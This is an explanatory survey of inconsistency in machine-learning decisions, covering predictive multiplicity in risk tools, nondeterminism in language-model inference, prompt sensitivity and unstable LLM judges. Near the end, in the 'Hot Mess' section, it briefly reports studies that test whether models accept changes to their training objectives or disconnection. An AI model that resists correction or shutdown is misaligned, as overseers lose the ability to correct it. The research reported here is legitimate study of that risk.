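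$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h}\, \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)]$$

$$\text{discrepancy} = \max_{h}\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two models disagree and 0 otherwise. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one near-best model decides differently from $h_0$. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that would change on switching from $h_0$ to a single near-best model. Ambiguity can be much larger, because a different model may dissent on each case. Discrepancy can't exceed twice the error rate of $h_0$ plus $\epsilon$, so a model with 10% error and a tolerance of one percentage point has a limit of 21%.

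Marx and colleagues measured discrepancy and ambiguity on eight US datasets about re-arrest and failure to appear in court. Two of the datasets came from ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, the risk-assessment tool in Yu's example. On the ProPublica dataset about re-arrest for any crime, the best linear classifier was wrong about a third of the time. With a tolerance of one percentage point, discrepancy was 17% and ambiguity was 44%. Across all eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

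The 44% is the share of people whose prediction somebody could reverse with almost no loss of accuracy, not the share whose prediction would change after ordinary retraining. For each person, the researchers searched for the most accurate classifier that would decide the case the other way, then checked whether it was within the tolerance. The search included models that a developer would be unlikely to find by chance. When the researchers instead fitted 1,100 classifiers with standard software, varying only the settings, ambiguity was 10% and discrepancy 7%. The 44% figure is the relevant one if you suspect a developer of choosing a model to get a particular result, but it is probably too pessimistic if you're only worried about bad luck.

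Adding a second criterion may still leave many models to choose from. On the same COMPAS dataset, Marx and colleagues tried choosing the model with the smallest gap in accuracy between African-Americans and other groups, and 102 models still came within a point of the best. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends the two measures to risk scores and reports that both vary considerably with the performance metric used to decide which models are near-best.

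### Retraining on different samples

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, come closer to measuring luck. They draw about 100 random samples from the same training records, train a model on each, and calculate the chance that two of the models agree about a given person. They call this the person's self-consistency. If $B_1$ of $B$ models say "yes" and $B_0$ say "no", it is

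$$1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

With 101 models, a split of 90 to 11 gives 0.80, and a split of 51 to 50 gives just under 0.5.

They did this on the COMPAS data with random forests, each of which is already a vote among many decision trees. About half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning at least 18% of the models predicted the opposite of the majority. For nearly a quarter, self-consistency was around 0.5, so their predictions were essentially coin tosses. On Old Adult, another common benchmark, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9.

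Conflicting predictions may affect some groups more than others. In COMPAS data on violent re-arrest, Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people. Cooper and her co-authors found practically no racial difference in self-consistency on COMPAS, but in Old Adult they found that predictions were less consistent for men than for women. The two teams used different measures and types of model, so their COMPAS results don't directly contradict each other.

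Single models in Cooper's experiments also had very different error rates for different groups, but most of these gaps nearly vanished when the researchers combined many models. They conclude that fairness studies based on a handful of models are unreliable. This is a good reason to distrust those studies, but people subject to a deployed system are still affected by whatever gap its particular model has.

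Singh and Castillo (2026) found much better agreement in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, and built 78 similarly accurate scoring systems from records of more than 17,500 releases. Two of the systems picked at random agreed about a random inmate 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of inmates, even though the weights they gave to particular facts varied a lot. The disagreements were mostly about people close to the cut-off. Similar accuracy did not guarantee this much agreement, because by the paper's formula, 78 models that are each wrong 35% of the time, roughly the error rate of their basic scoring system, could agree as rarely as 54% of the time.

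Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have helped. They accepted only models in which worse indicators never lower the risk score and error rates are similar across groups. But *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* cites research in which requiring fairness between groups made individual predictions more arbitrary, so requiring similar error rates may not have helped.

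The 78 systems may also have agreed because they all learned from the same records. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, used artificial data to test how much this matters. Half of their test points came from a region where "yes" and "no" were equally common, so good models should have split evenly there. Yet 10,000 decision trees trained on identical records, with various settings and seeds, behaved much alike in that region, while just 200 trees trained on resampled records revealed most of the conflict. Results on US census survey data were similar. Frohnapfel and colleagues define "equally good" loosely, accepting models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best. Still, 91% probably overestimates how often two Catalan models would agree if each had learned from a different sample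 of inmates.

### Same test score, different behaviour elsewhere

Models may also agree on ordinary test cases and diverge later. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. The developer can't distinguish these models by their test results, so arbitrary details of training determine which one the developer gets.

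The simplest example in D'Amour's paper is an epidemic. In a standard model of infection, cases at first grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how many days people stay infectious. Early case counts are enough to estimate this difference, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. A $\beta$ of 0.3 with a $D$ of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a $\beta$ of 0.4 with a $D$ of 5. Both pairs fit the early data perfectly, but at the predicted peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once with the first pair and 15% with the second. In D'Amour's simulation, forecasts that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

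In the main experiments, the researchers trained 50 neural networks to classify images, changing only the random seed. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, their accuracy averaged about 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Two models disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet photographs but on 51% of those in ObjectNet, which show everyday objects in unusual settings. Part of the increase comes from the choice of objects, since the models already disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of objects. Low accuracy also leaves more room for disagreement. Models with a larger, more accurate network disagreed less, but their rate still rose from 9% to 25% when the kinds of objects were the same.

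Unfamiliar data (distribution shift) are only part of the cause, because identically trained models can fail on them in different ways. Picking the model with the best test score doesn't solve the problem. When D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure from mostly British data, a predictor's performance on British people correlated only weakly (0.135) with its performance on others. They also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, and the copies' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. A clinic with that camera couldn't tell from the usual test score how well its copy would perform.

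### Language models

The random seed matters for language models too. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, five times from scratch, then fine-tuned each version (trained it further on a particular task) 20 times. On a test of judging whether two sentences mean similar things, all the models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers also checked whether the models associated professions with women in proportion to the share of women who work in them. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

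Later work suggests that larger models agree more across random seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. The probabilities converged sharply early in training, then diverged. Later they slowly converged again, faster in larger models and not at all in the smaller ones. Agreement was also less reliable for rare words and content words than for common words such as "the". Since answers often depend on a name or a technical term, an average over all words may make the models' answers look more alike than they are.

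Content moderation is the clearest example among decisions about people. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) reports that language models with similar average accuracy at detecting toxic text often classify the same text differently, so whether a post stays up may depend on the random seed. Such evidence is scarce for large models because, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes, fine-tuning them is expensive and few researchers repeat it with several seeds.

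*Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (2024) proposes a check for language models that make predictions from tables of data, which takes less computation than retraining. The check examines one model's predictions for points close to the case in question in the model's internal representation. If those predictions vary, the case is more likely to be decided differently after retraining. This is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't replace retraining the model.

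### Whether this counts as noise

An applicant who is refused a loan because of the random seed is in much the same position as a defendant who happens to get the harsher judge, since the seed has nothing to do with whether the applicant will repay. But a court with several judges can give two similar offenders different sentences on the same day, while a bank with one model gives identical applicants the same answer, so a refused applicant can't point to an identical one who was approved.

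The error equation is consistent with both views. If 60% of the near-best models would accept an applicant who deserves a loan, the average answer is 0.6, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The squared bias is then (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and the noise variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. They add up to 0.40, which is the chance of a wrong refusal before the bank has picked a model. If the bank then picks a model that refuses the applicant, the error is 1 and all of it is bias, as happened when the court gave every case to Judge B.

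Disagreement between equally accurate models is noise if several of them are really in use, or if the question is how reliable the training procedure is. Hospitals that each train their own model have noise between them. When a lender retrains its model every year, an applicant's answer can change although nothing about the applicant has. If there is a single model that never changes, "noise" is the wrong word, but people can still complain that the decision is arbitrary. Treating all applicants equally doesn't explain why the bank used this model and not an equally accurate one that would have said yes. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for this difficulty.

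Every rule has to draw a line somewhere, and people close to it will always be unlucky. The bank could fairly say this about the Catalan disagreements, which were mostly borderline. But a refused borrower doesn't know that another model would have drawn the line elsewhere, whereas exam candidates know the pass mark and how far they fell short of it. Even the reason for the refusal may hold for only one model, since *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that models can reach the same decision from different facts about a person.

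### Averaging, abstaining and their costs

The standard remedy is to train many models and take a majority vote, a method called ensembling. If each model independently has a 60% chance of returning "yes" for a case, a vote of 101 models returns "yes" about 98% of the time. This makes the decision far more repeatable, though not necessarily right. If the chance is 50%, the vote is as random as a single model's output. Models trained on samples of the same records also share any peculiarities of those records, which voting can't remove. The decision also becomes harder to explain, because the 101 outputs rarely all have the same reason behind them.

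Cooper and colleagues therefore let the system abstain when a person's self-consistency is below 0.75, roughly when more than 15% of the models dissent. On Old Adult, single models had an average error of 17%. The vote was wrong for 8% of the people it decided, and would have been wrong for close to 40% of those on whom the system abstained. But on COMPAS, random forests would have abstained on almost half of the cases. Voting in two rounds reduces abstentions but raises the error rate, to 14% on Old Adult. Somebody still has to decide the remaining cases, and if a panel of people does so, the noise between human judges returns in the cases where the data are least informative.

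Frohnapfel and colleagues favour this kind of human oversight and want developers to supply a conflict ratio for each person, the share of near-best models whose outputs differ from the majority decision. They argue that supplying this ratio would help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which calls for information on accuracy for "specific persons". The full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a company could argue that figures for groups are enough.

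Singh and Castillo prefer to give each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the 78 systems produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. For people released in 2019, this wrongly flagged 28% of those who did not reoffend, compared with 43% for their basic scoring system. It missed 31% of those who did reoffend, compared with 17% for the basic system and 84% for the existing tool. The policy worked well partly because most released prisoners don't return to prison. Adding more systems can lower an inmate's minimum score but never raise it, so somebody has to decide when to stop adding them.

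## Why a language model answers the same question in different ways

A language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, even when its weights never change. Some of this variation comes from the random draw that picks each token, and some from rounding in the computer's arithmetic. More comes from differences in wording, because two people rarely phrase a question the same way.

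### The random draw

Softmax is the name of the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities. If only two answers are possible, A with a score of $z_A$ and B with a score of $z_B$, it reduces to

$$p_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)/T}}$$

so the only things that matter are the gap between the scores and the temperature $T$. A gap of 2.2 at a temperature of 1 gives A a probability of 0.9. Two runs contradict each other if one produces A and the other B, which can happen in either order, so the chance is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Somebody who asks twice will get contradictory answers nearly one time in five, even though the model favours A by nine to one.

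With the same scores, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of A to 0.988 and cuts contradictions to 2.4% of pairs. A temperature of 2 lowers the probability to 0.75, and 37.5% of pairs then contradict each other. At a temperature of zero there are no contradictions, because greedy decoding always picks A. The error rate then falls from 10% to zero if A is right, but rises from 90% to 100% if B is right.

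Most answers are longer than one token. When a model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of a given answer is the share of runs that end in it, and this depends on every token sampled along the way. One early token can change the conclusion, and the variation tends to grow with the length of the task. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so it produces a single answer, which may not be the one that most random runs would reach.

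*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier tests in which language models repeated their verdicts as little as 70% of the time at a temperature of 1 and more than 95% of the time at a temperature of zero. If random sampling were the only source of variation, the second figure would be 100%.

### Arithmetic at temperature zero

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, explains the consequences with an imaginary computer that keeps three digits. It adds 1230 and 23.4, gets 1253.4, and has to store 1250. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions:

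- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 means a 1 followed by 20 zeros. In the first line, the 0.1 is lost because the computer doesn't have enough digits to store it alongside such a large number. In the second, the large numbers cancel before the 0.1 is added. He also took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero and had a computer add them in many random orders, which produced 102 different totals, all tiny.

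A computer that adds numbers in the same order makes the same rounding errors each time, so rounding alone doesn't explain why the same request can give different results. He mostly rejects the common explanation that graphics processors (GPUs) do many calculations at once and add up the results in whatever order they finish. When he repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. According to the post, none of the operations a language model normally uses to produce text depends on which calculation finishes first.

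The order in which numbers are added depends on how many other people are using the server. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. With a large batch, each processor core can compute whole sums by itself, but with a small batch some cores would be idle, so the software may split a sum between cores and add up the subtotals. Adding 100 numbers one after another can round differently from adding five subtotals of 20 numbers each. The scores for your request therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is, although nothing from other users' texts gets into your answer.

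Such small differences have no effect when one token is clearly ahead, but they can change which token greedy decoding picks when the top two are almost tied. The model then computes everything after that token from a different context, so the rest of the answer may diverge as well.

He tested this by requesting 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from Qwen3-235B, a large openly available model, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so these answers don't contradict each other. The test shows that wording varies at temperature zero, but it doesn't measure how often the facts vary.

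The solution is to make the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. He rewrote the three kinds of operation that involve long sums. For attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens, this meant fixing the size of the pieces each sum is split into, rather than their number. A sum over 1,000 positions always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, instead of four pieces of 250 one time and two of 500 another. With these batch-invariant kernels (a kernel is a small program for one operation), all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

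Making a model's output reproducible slows it down. In a trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the default version of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. Improving the attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than the default. He attributes much of the slowdown to code that had not yet been optimised. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation for why answers vary and describes adding the deterministic kernels to SGLang, a similar program.

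Batch-invariant kernels guarantee identical results only on the same hardware and software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of GPUs can also change a model's answers under greedy decoding. The problem is worst in reasoning models because they write long chains of intermediate steps, and a rounding difference that changes an early token can change the rest of the chain.

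The kernels may also fail to keep answers consistent under heavy load. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) ran a model with batch-invariant kernels on their own server. The kernels reduced disagreement between runs while the server was quiet, but when many requests arrived at once, disagreement rose 8.4-fold, to about the level of commercial services. Presumably some step of the calculation still depended on the load. He's post describes one possible cause. Servers often process a long request in several parts, and the way they divide it can also change the order of addition.

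### Changing the words

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a US court had to decide whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". One of the judges, Kevin Newsom, asked language models what the word ordinarily means, and suggested in his opinion that they could help courts with such questions. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether such answers change when the question is rephrased.

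One study tested 15 models on 138 invented insurance disputes, phrasing the question about each dispute in nine ways. The plainest version was "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?" Others reversed the order to "no or yes", asked whether John was *not* covered, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered options A and B. The researchers compared the models' probabilities for the first token of the answer, so random sampling can't have caused the differences. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same judgment under all nine phrasings.

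That number makes the models people use look worse than they are. The 15 models included GPT-2, from 2019, and several very small ones, and none was a reasoning model. On the plain yes-or-no question, six of them gave the same answer for at least 127 of the 138 disputes, whatever the facts. A model that always answers "yes" has no occasion noise, but its judgment reverses when the question asks whether John is *not* covered. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, gave the same judgment under at least seven of the nine phrasings for 125 of the disputes.

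Some of the phrasings are also hard to follow. Four of them, three with "disagree" or "not" and one with lettered options, produced about two thirds of the minority answers. Without those four, about a third of the combinations were unanimous. People might also stumble over "do you disagree with the statement that John is not covered", but the human participants in Purushothama and colleagues' comparison hadn't answered all nine versions. The study therefore shows that these models are unstable, but it doesn't establish that they are less stable than people.

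Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which somebody with a stake in the outcome tries different phrasings until one gives the answer they want. Running each prompt at temperature zero would not prevent this, and would even help the shopper, because the favourable answer would then be easy to reproduce in court.

A model's answer also depends on the format it is required to use. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, examined openly available models that score text differently when they have to answer "true" or "false" instead of giving a rating from 1 to 5. They found that these models form a common internal signal for the quality of the text, then convert it into each format through separate, more fragile steps. If that is right, some of the inconsistency arises after the model has assessed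 the text, and researchers with access to the model's internals could avoid it by reading the signal directly.

The text under assessment can change too, without changing its meaning. *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, the September 2026 test that added social-media filler to passages, also tried typos. The models had to decide which of two people a passage supported, or neither, for questions that invite a stereotype, such as who lacked stamina. The researchers put typos in roughly three words out of ten, a level they consider realistic for text messages, and compared the decisions on 3,822 passages with those on the clean versions:

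| Model | Decisions changed | From neutral to one person | From one person to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7% | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 112 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.2% | 31 | 9 |

When typos changed Llama's verdict to or from neutral, the change was almost always away from neutral. (The remaining changes were from one person to the other.) Llama judged about 55% of the passages neutral on clean text, and the typos would reduce this to 49%. A researcher who used Llama to measure stereotyping in social-media posts would find more stereotyping than in edited text with the same content, and a larger sample wouldn't correct this because the error isn't random.

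The paper's explanation, which was not tested directly, is that a model needs the whole passage to reach a neutral verdict but may need only a fragment to name one person. GPT-5.4 ran on OpenAI's servers, so the few changes in its answers, which were almost equally common in both directions, may just be ordinary variation between runs. All the passages come from only 42 question templates, though the imbalance for Llama appeared in 41 of them.

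A model's consistency across translations and paraphrases is hard to measure. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models assess the safety of chatbot answers in English and in five machine translations. On questions about regulated matters such as finance, the verdicts of one model, Command-A, matched across languages 98.7% of the time. But it called nearly everything safe, so its verdicts would have matched almost as often if it had ignored the text. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.09. Both numbers are needed, because a few exceptions can pull alpha down sharply when almost all the verdicts are the same. The models also ran at their default temperatures, so some of the differences between languages may come from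 random sampling.

### How often LLM judges change their verdicts

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares answers, usually from other language models. Developers use LLM judges to rank models and select training data. Asking a judge the same question 50 times is easy, so there is good evidence on how consistent LLM judges are.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 29 tasks with two candidate answers each. Each model compared every pair of answers 50 times at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a task differed from the most common verdict. Yagubyan describes this as one comparison in seven changing on a second run, which understates how often two runs disagree. If verdicts split 90 to 10, for example, 10% are in the minority, but two runs disagree 18% of the time. Across the whole test,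 the rate of disagreement between two runs must be between about 14% and 24%.

Verdicts varied much more on some tasks than on others. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on 8 of the 29 tasks, but on another 8, more than a fifth of its verdicts differed from the most common one. Verdicts on knowledge questions were stable, while those on coding, writing and reasoning varied more. In the worst case, 56% of verdicts differed from the most common one, a share that can exceed half because the models could also declare a tie. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so most everyday comparisons should be more stable. But when two leading models compete for first place in a ranking, their answers are often about this close in quality.

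At a temperature of zero, the share of minority verdicts fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remainder to the arithmetic on OpenAI's servers. Some verdicts may also have changed because the order of the answers did, if the software shuffled them as it did in the main experiment. A judge that always picked the first answer would reverse its verdict in about half of the shuffled runs, and one task at temperature zero did have a rate of 50%.

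Numerical scores vary too. In Yagubyan's test, 44.7% of the variance in scores arose between runs on the same answer, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points on a 10-point scale. The average gap between the two candidates was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, so a single pair of scores is weak evidence of which is better. *Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) found similar instability with five models and questions from a real company's system. Scores varied even at a temperature of zero, most of all for completeness. A lower temperature made GPT-4o and Gemini more stable but had little or no consistent effect on Anthropic's models. Companies use such scores to decide, for example, which answers a person should check, so an answer near the threshold may be flagged on one run but not on the next.

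Zhu and Zhang's study is the strictest of these tests because they preregistered it, fixing the method and the pass marks before collecting the data. They wanted to know whether a language model can predict from part of a worked solution whether the final answer will be right. They never got to test this because the model, which was their measuring instrument, failed its checks.

In one check, Zhu and Zhang had a model rank ten candidates in each of 100 requests, then sent exactly the same requests again the next day. They required 99 identical rankings, the strictest measure and the one they had committed to in advance, and got 78. The winner was the same in 95 of the 100 repeats, and any two candidates kept the same order 98.6% of the time. Half of the 22 changed rankings differed only by one swap between adjacent candidates. Because all these figures describe the same data, anyone who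 reports a model's consistency as a judge can make it look better or worse by choosing among them.

The researchers first described the change as overnight drift. They then repeated the requests several times on the same day and again on different days, and the rankings matched 80.5% of the time within a day and 80.0% between days. Because the rankings varied about as much within a day as between days, the change was noise rather than drift. Four providers in three jurisdictions had similar results, with typical agreement between 74% and 88%. The batch-size mechanism would fit all of these results, but an outside user can't confirm it because the information returned with each answer doesn't show what else the server was doing.

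Another check failed because the solutions being ranked were too similar. A model estimated the probability that each of four solutions was correct, then did so again in the same session. Its estimates typically moved by only 0.7 percentage points, but the two rankings had a median correlation of just 0.40. For about 84% of the problems, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, and the smallest gap between two estimates was typically 0.0000000003, so a tiny disturbance could reverse their order. The result is mainly a warning against asking for rankings of things that are practically equal, and Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their choice of tasks created the problem.

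### Occasion noise, pattern noise or bias

Random draws and rounding change a model's answer even when the request is exactly the same, so both cause occasion noise. Mood causes the same kind of noise in human judges, but an operator can turn most of it off in a model.

Differences between phrasings are more like differences between judges. Changing "do you agree that John is covered" to "do you agree that John is not covered" shifted the share of "covered" judgments by 64 percentage points for Llama-70B, the largest open model that Purushothama and colleagues tested. Such a shift in the average is level noise, like the difference between a severe judge and a lenient one. If a phrasing changes the answer only for certain disputes, the result is pattern noise.

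An organisation has this kind of noise only if its staff word their prompts differently. If they all use one template, this variation disappears, but any slant in the template's wording biases all the answers. The choice of template can matter a good deal. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions for ten of the tasks without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 combinations of judge and task. Each majority came from 20 runs, which is usually enough to give a stable verdict, so chance probably explains only a small part of these changes.

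Typos and filler change the record of the case but not the question, as happens when clerks count convictions differently. Answers also depend on the model. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 classed most answers about regulated matters as unsafe because it treated any such advice as unsafe, while the other models accepted most of them.

### What voting removes

The usual remedy for occasion noise is to ask the question several times and take the majority answer. For the model that gives A with probability 0.9, a majority vote of three runs returns A 97.2% of the time, and two such votes differ 5.4% of the time, compared with 18% for two single runs. With eleven runs per vote, two votes differ less than 0.1% of the time.

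Real judges need more votes, because some questions are much more evenly split than that. In Yagubyan's data, one run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time on average. Reaching 90% took three runs, and reaching 95% took eleven. For the less stable half of the tasks, reaching 90% took fifteen runs, and 50 weren't enough for 95%. When a judge is evenly split between two answers, it would be more honest to report a tie.

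Averaging repeated answers can't create a distinction that isn't there. Zhu and Zhang simulated replacing each probability estimate with 500 yes-or-no answers, which would have taken 748,000 requests, and the rankings still failed the stability test in all 500 simulations. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. For probabilities near one half, reducing that error to the size of the typical smallest gap between two solutions would have taken more than 10¹⁸ answers per solution.

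Voting also doesn't remove an error that is the same on every run. Norman and colleagues looked for one such error, position bias, in 21 LLM judges, using about 541,000 judgments at temperature zero. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured how often the answer shown first won, compared with 50%. Qwen 3 8B had the largest bias, at 19.2 percentage points, even though its verdicts were highly repeatable, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 12.5 points and a reliability of 0.988. A developer who tested only for repeatability would have rated both judges among the best.

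Among the judges, the bias was below half a percentage point for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but 8.3 points for GPT-5.4, one of the newest models in the test. Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini, as a judge, tended to prefer the first answer, which won the majority in 21 of 29 tasks. That evidence is weaker because GPT-4o-mini had also written every first answer, so it may have favoured its own style rather than the position.

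Suppose a judge picks answer A 80% of the time when A comes first but only 40% of the time when it comes second. If A always comes first, a majority vote of eleven runs picks it 99% of the time. If A always comes second, the same vote picks B 75% of the time. Voting makes each verdict look more certain but doesn't bring the two closer. If A comes first in half the runs and second in the other half, it gets 60% of the votes on average, and a vote of 100 runs picks it about 98% of the time. Changing the order turns a fixed bias into variation between runs, which voting can reduce.

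The same method works for other arbitrary features of a prompt. In an early version of their study, Zhu and Zhang had a model answer "A" or "B" to indicate whether a solution was correct. When they swapped the meanings of the letters, the ranking of the solutions tended to reverse, with a median correlation of −0.63. They then asked every question both ways and averaged the results, which cancels most of the effect. Asking a question in several phrasings can reduce the effect of wording in the same way, but people can only vary the features they suspect matter. And if a model misjudges a case under every order, label and phrasing, combining its answers won't correct the error.

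Running one model more times doesn't reduce the differences between models. In *MÖVE*, the German public-sector test, averaging ten runs of one judge would cut that judge's random variation by about two thirds, but the larger spread between the three judges would hardly change. A panel of different models can reduce that spread, but less so if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

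## Inconsistent errors in long reasoning and long tasks

An LLM judge usually returns one short verdict. An AI agent is a language model that can also take actions, such as running programs or editing files, and it may go through hundreds of steps before it finishes a task. A small early difference between two runs of an agent therefore has much more time to grow.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues asked how models would fail as they become more capable and their tasks get longer. A model might fail the same way every time, as it would if it competently pursued a goal nobody intended. Or it might be a "hot mess" that pursues no goal and fails differently on each attempt. They treat the first as bias and the second as variance.

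### Measuring error-incoherence

For a set of questions $i$, error-incoherence (the share of error that comes from variance across repeated attempts) is

$$\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \left(\text{bias}_i^2 + \text{variance}_i\right)}$$

The options in a multiple-choice question aren't numbers, so the error equation needs adapting. One way is to use the Brier score, which treats each answer as a list of probabilities. If there are four options and A is right, the target is (1, 0, 0, 0). A model that picks B gives (0, 1, 0, 0), and the squared differences add up to an error of 2. If the model picks B every time, the entire error is bias.

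A model that guesses evenly among the four options is wrong three times in four, so its average error is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. Its average answer is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which gives a squared bias of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The other 0.75 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.5.

| Behaviour when A is right | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
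| Guesses evenly | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Picks A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Always reports 25% for each option | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The model in the third row is the most accurate and has the highest error-incoherence, even though it makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong. A high value therefore means only that a model doesn't make its mistakes every time, and those mistakes may all be the same. The model in the last row consistently says it doesn't know, and all of its error counts as bias.

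The study tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the openly available Qwen3 family, all of which can write out their reasoning before they answer. The tests covered graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and safety questions, such as whether the models would accept changes to their training objectives. For the software repairs, the target was to pass all the unit tests, which are small programs that each check one thing the software should do.

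On the science and general knowledge tests, the researchers ran each question 30 times, three times with each of ten different sets of sample questions before it. Some of the variance on those tests therefore comes from the prompt, not from random sampling. The main results for multiple-choice questions use a measure based on the logarithms of the probabilities, but the Brier score gave similar patterns.

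### Longer attempts

Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models wrote more before answering. It also rose with the number of actions in the coding tasks. On one safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt, but the researchers picked this example because it was among the most variable.

Difficulty could instead explain the result, because models wrote more on questions they were more likely to get wrong. A reader of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post on the discussion forum LessWrong, called the result trivial, arguing that harder tasks bring more mistakes and that mistakes are variance. But some mistakes are consistent, like those of the model that always picks B.

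The researchers controlled for difficulty by splitting each question's attempts at the median length, so that both halves contained the same questions. Error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half, while accuracy was about the same in both. They found a similar result on the coding tasks when they split the attempts by number of actions.

An attempt may be long because it has already gone wrong, so this doesn't prove that length causes inconsistency. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model reason for longer, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length were the cause, a bigger budget should have made the errors less consistent. An unusually long attempt is still a useful warning sign, but lowering the limit on reasoning might not make a model more consistent.

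### Larger models

Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on both easy and hard general knowledge questions. Their error-incoherence fell on the easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. As the models grew, bias fell at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones. For example, if squared bias falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and variance only from 0.4 to 0.3, total error halves but error-incoherence rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

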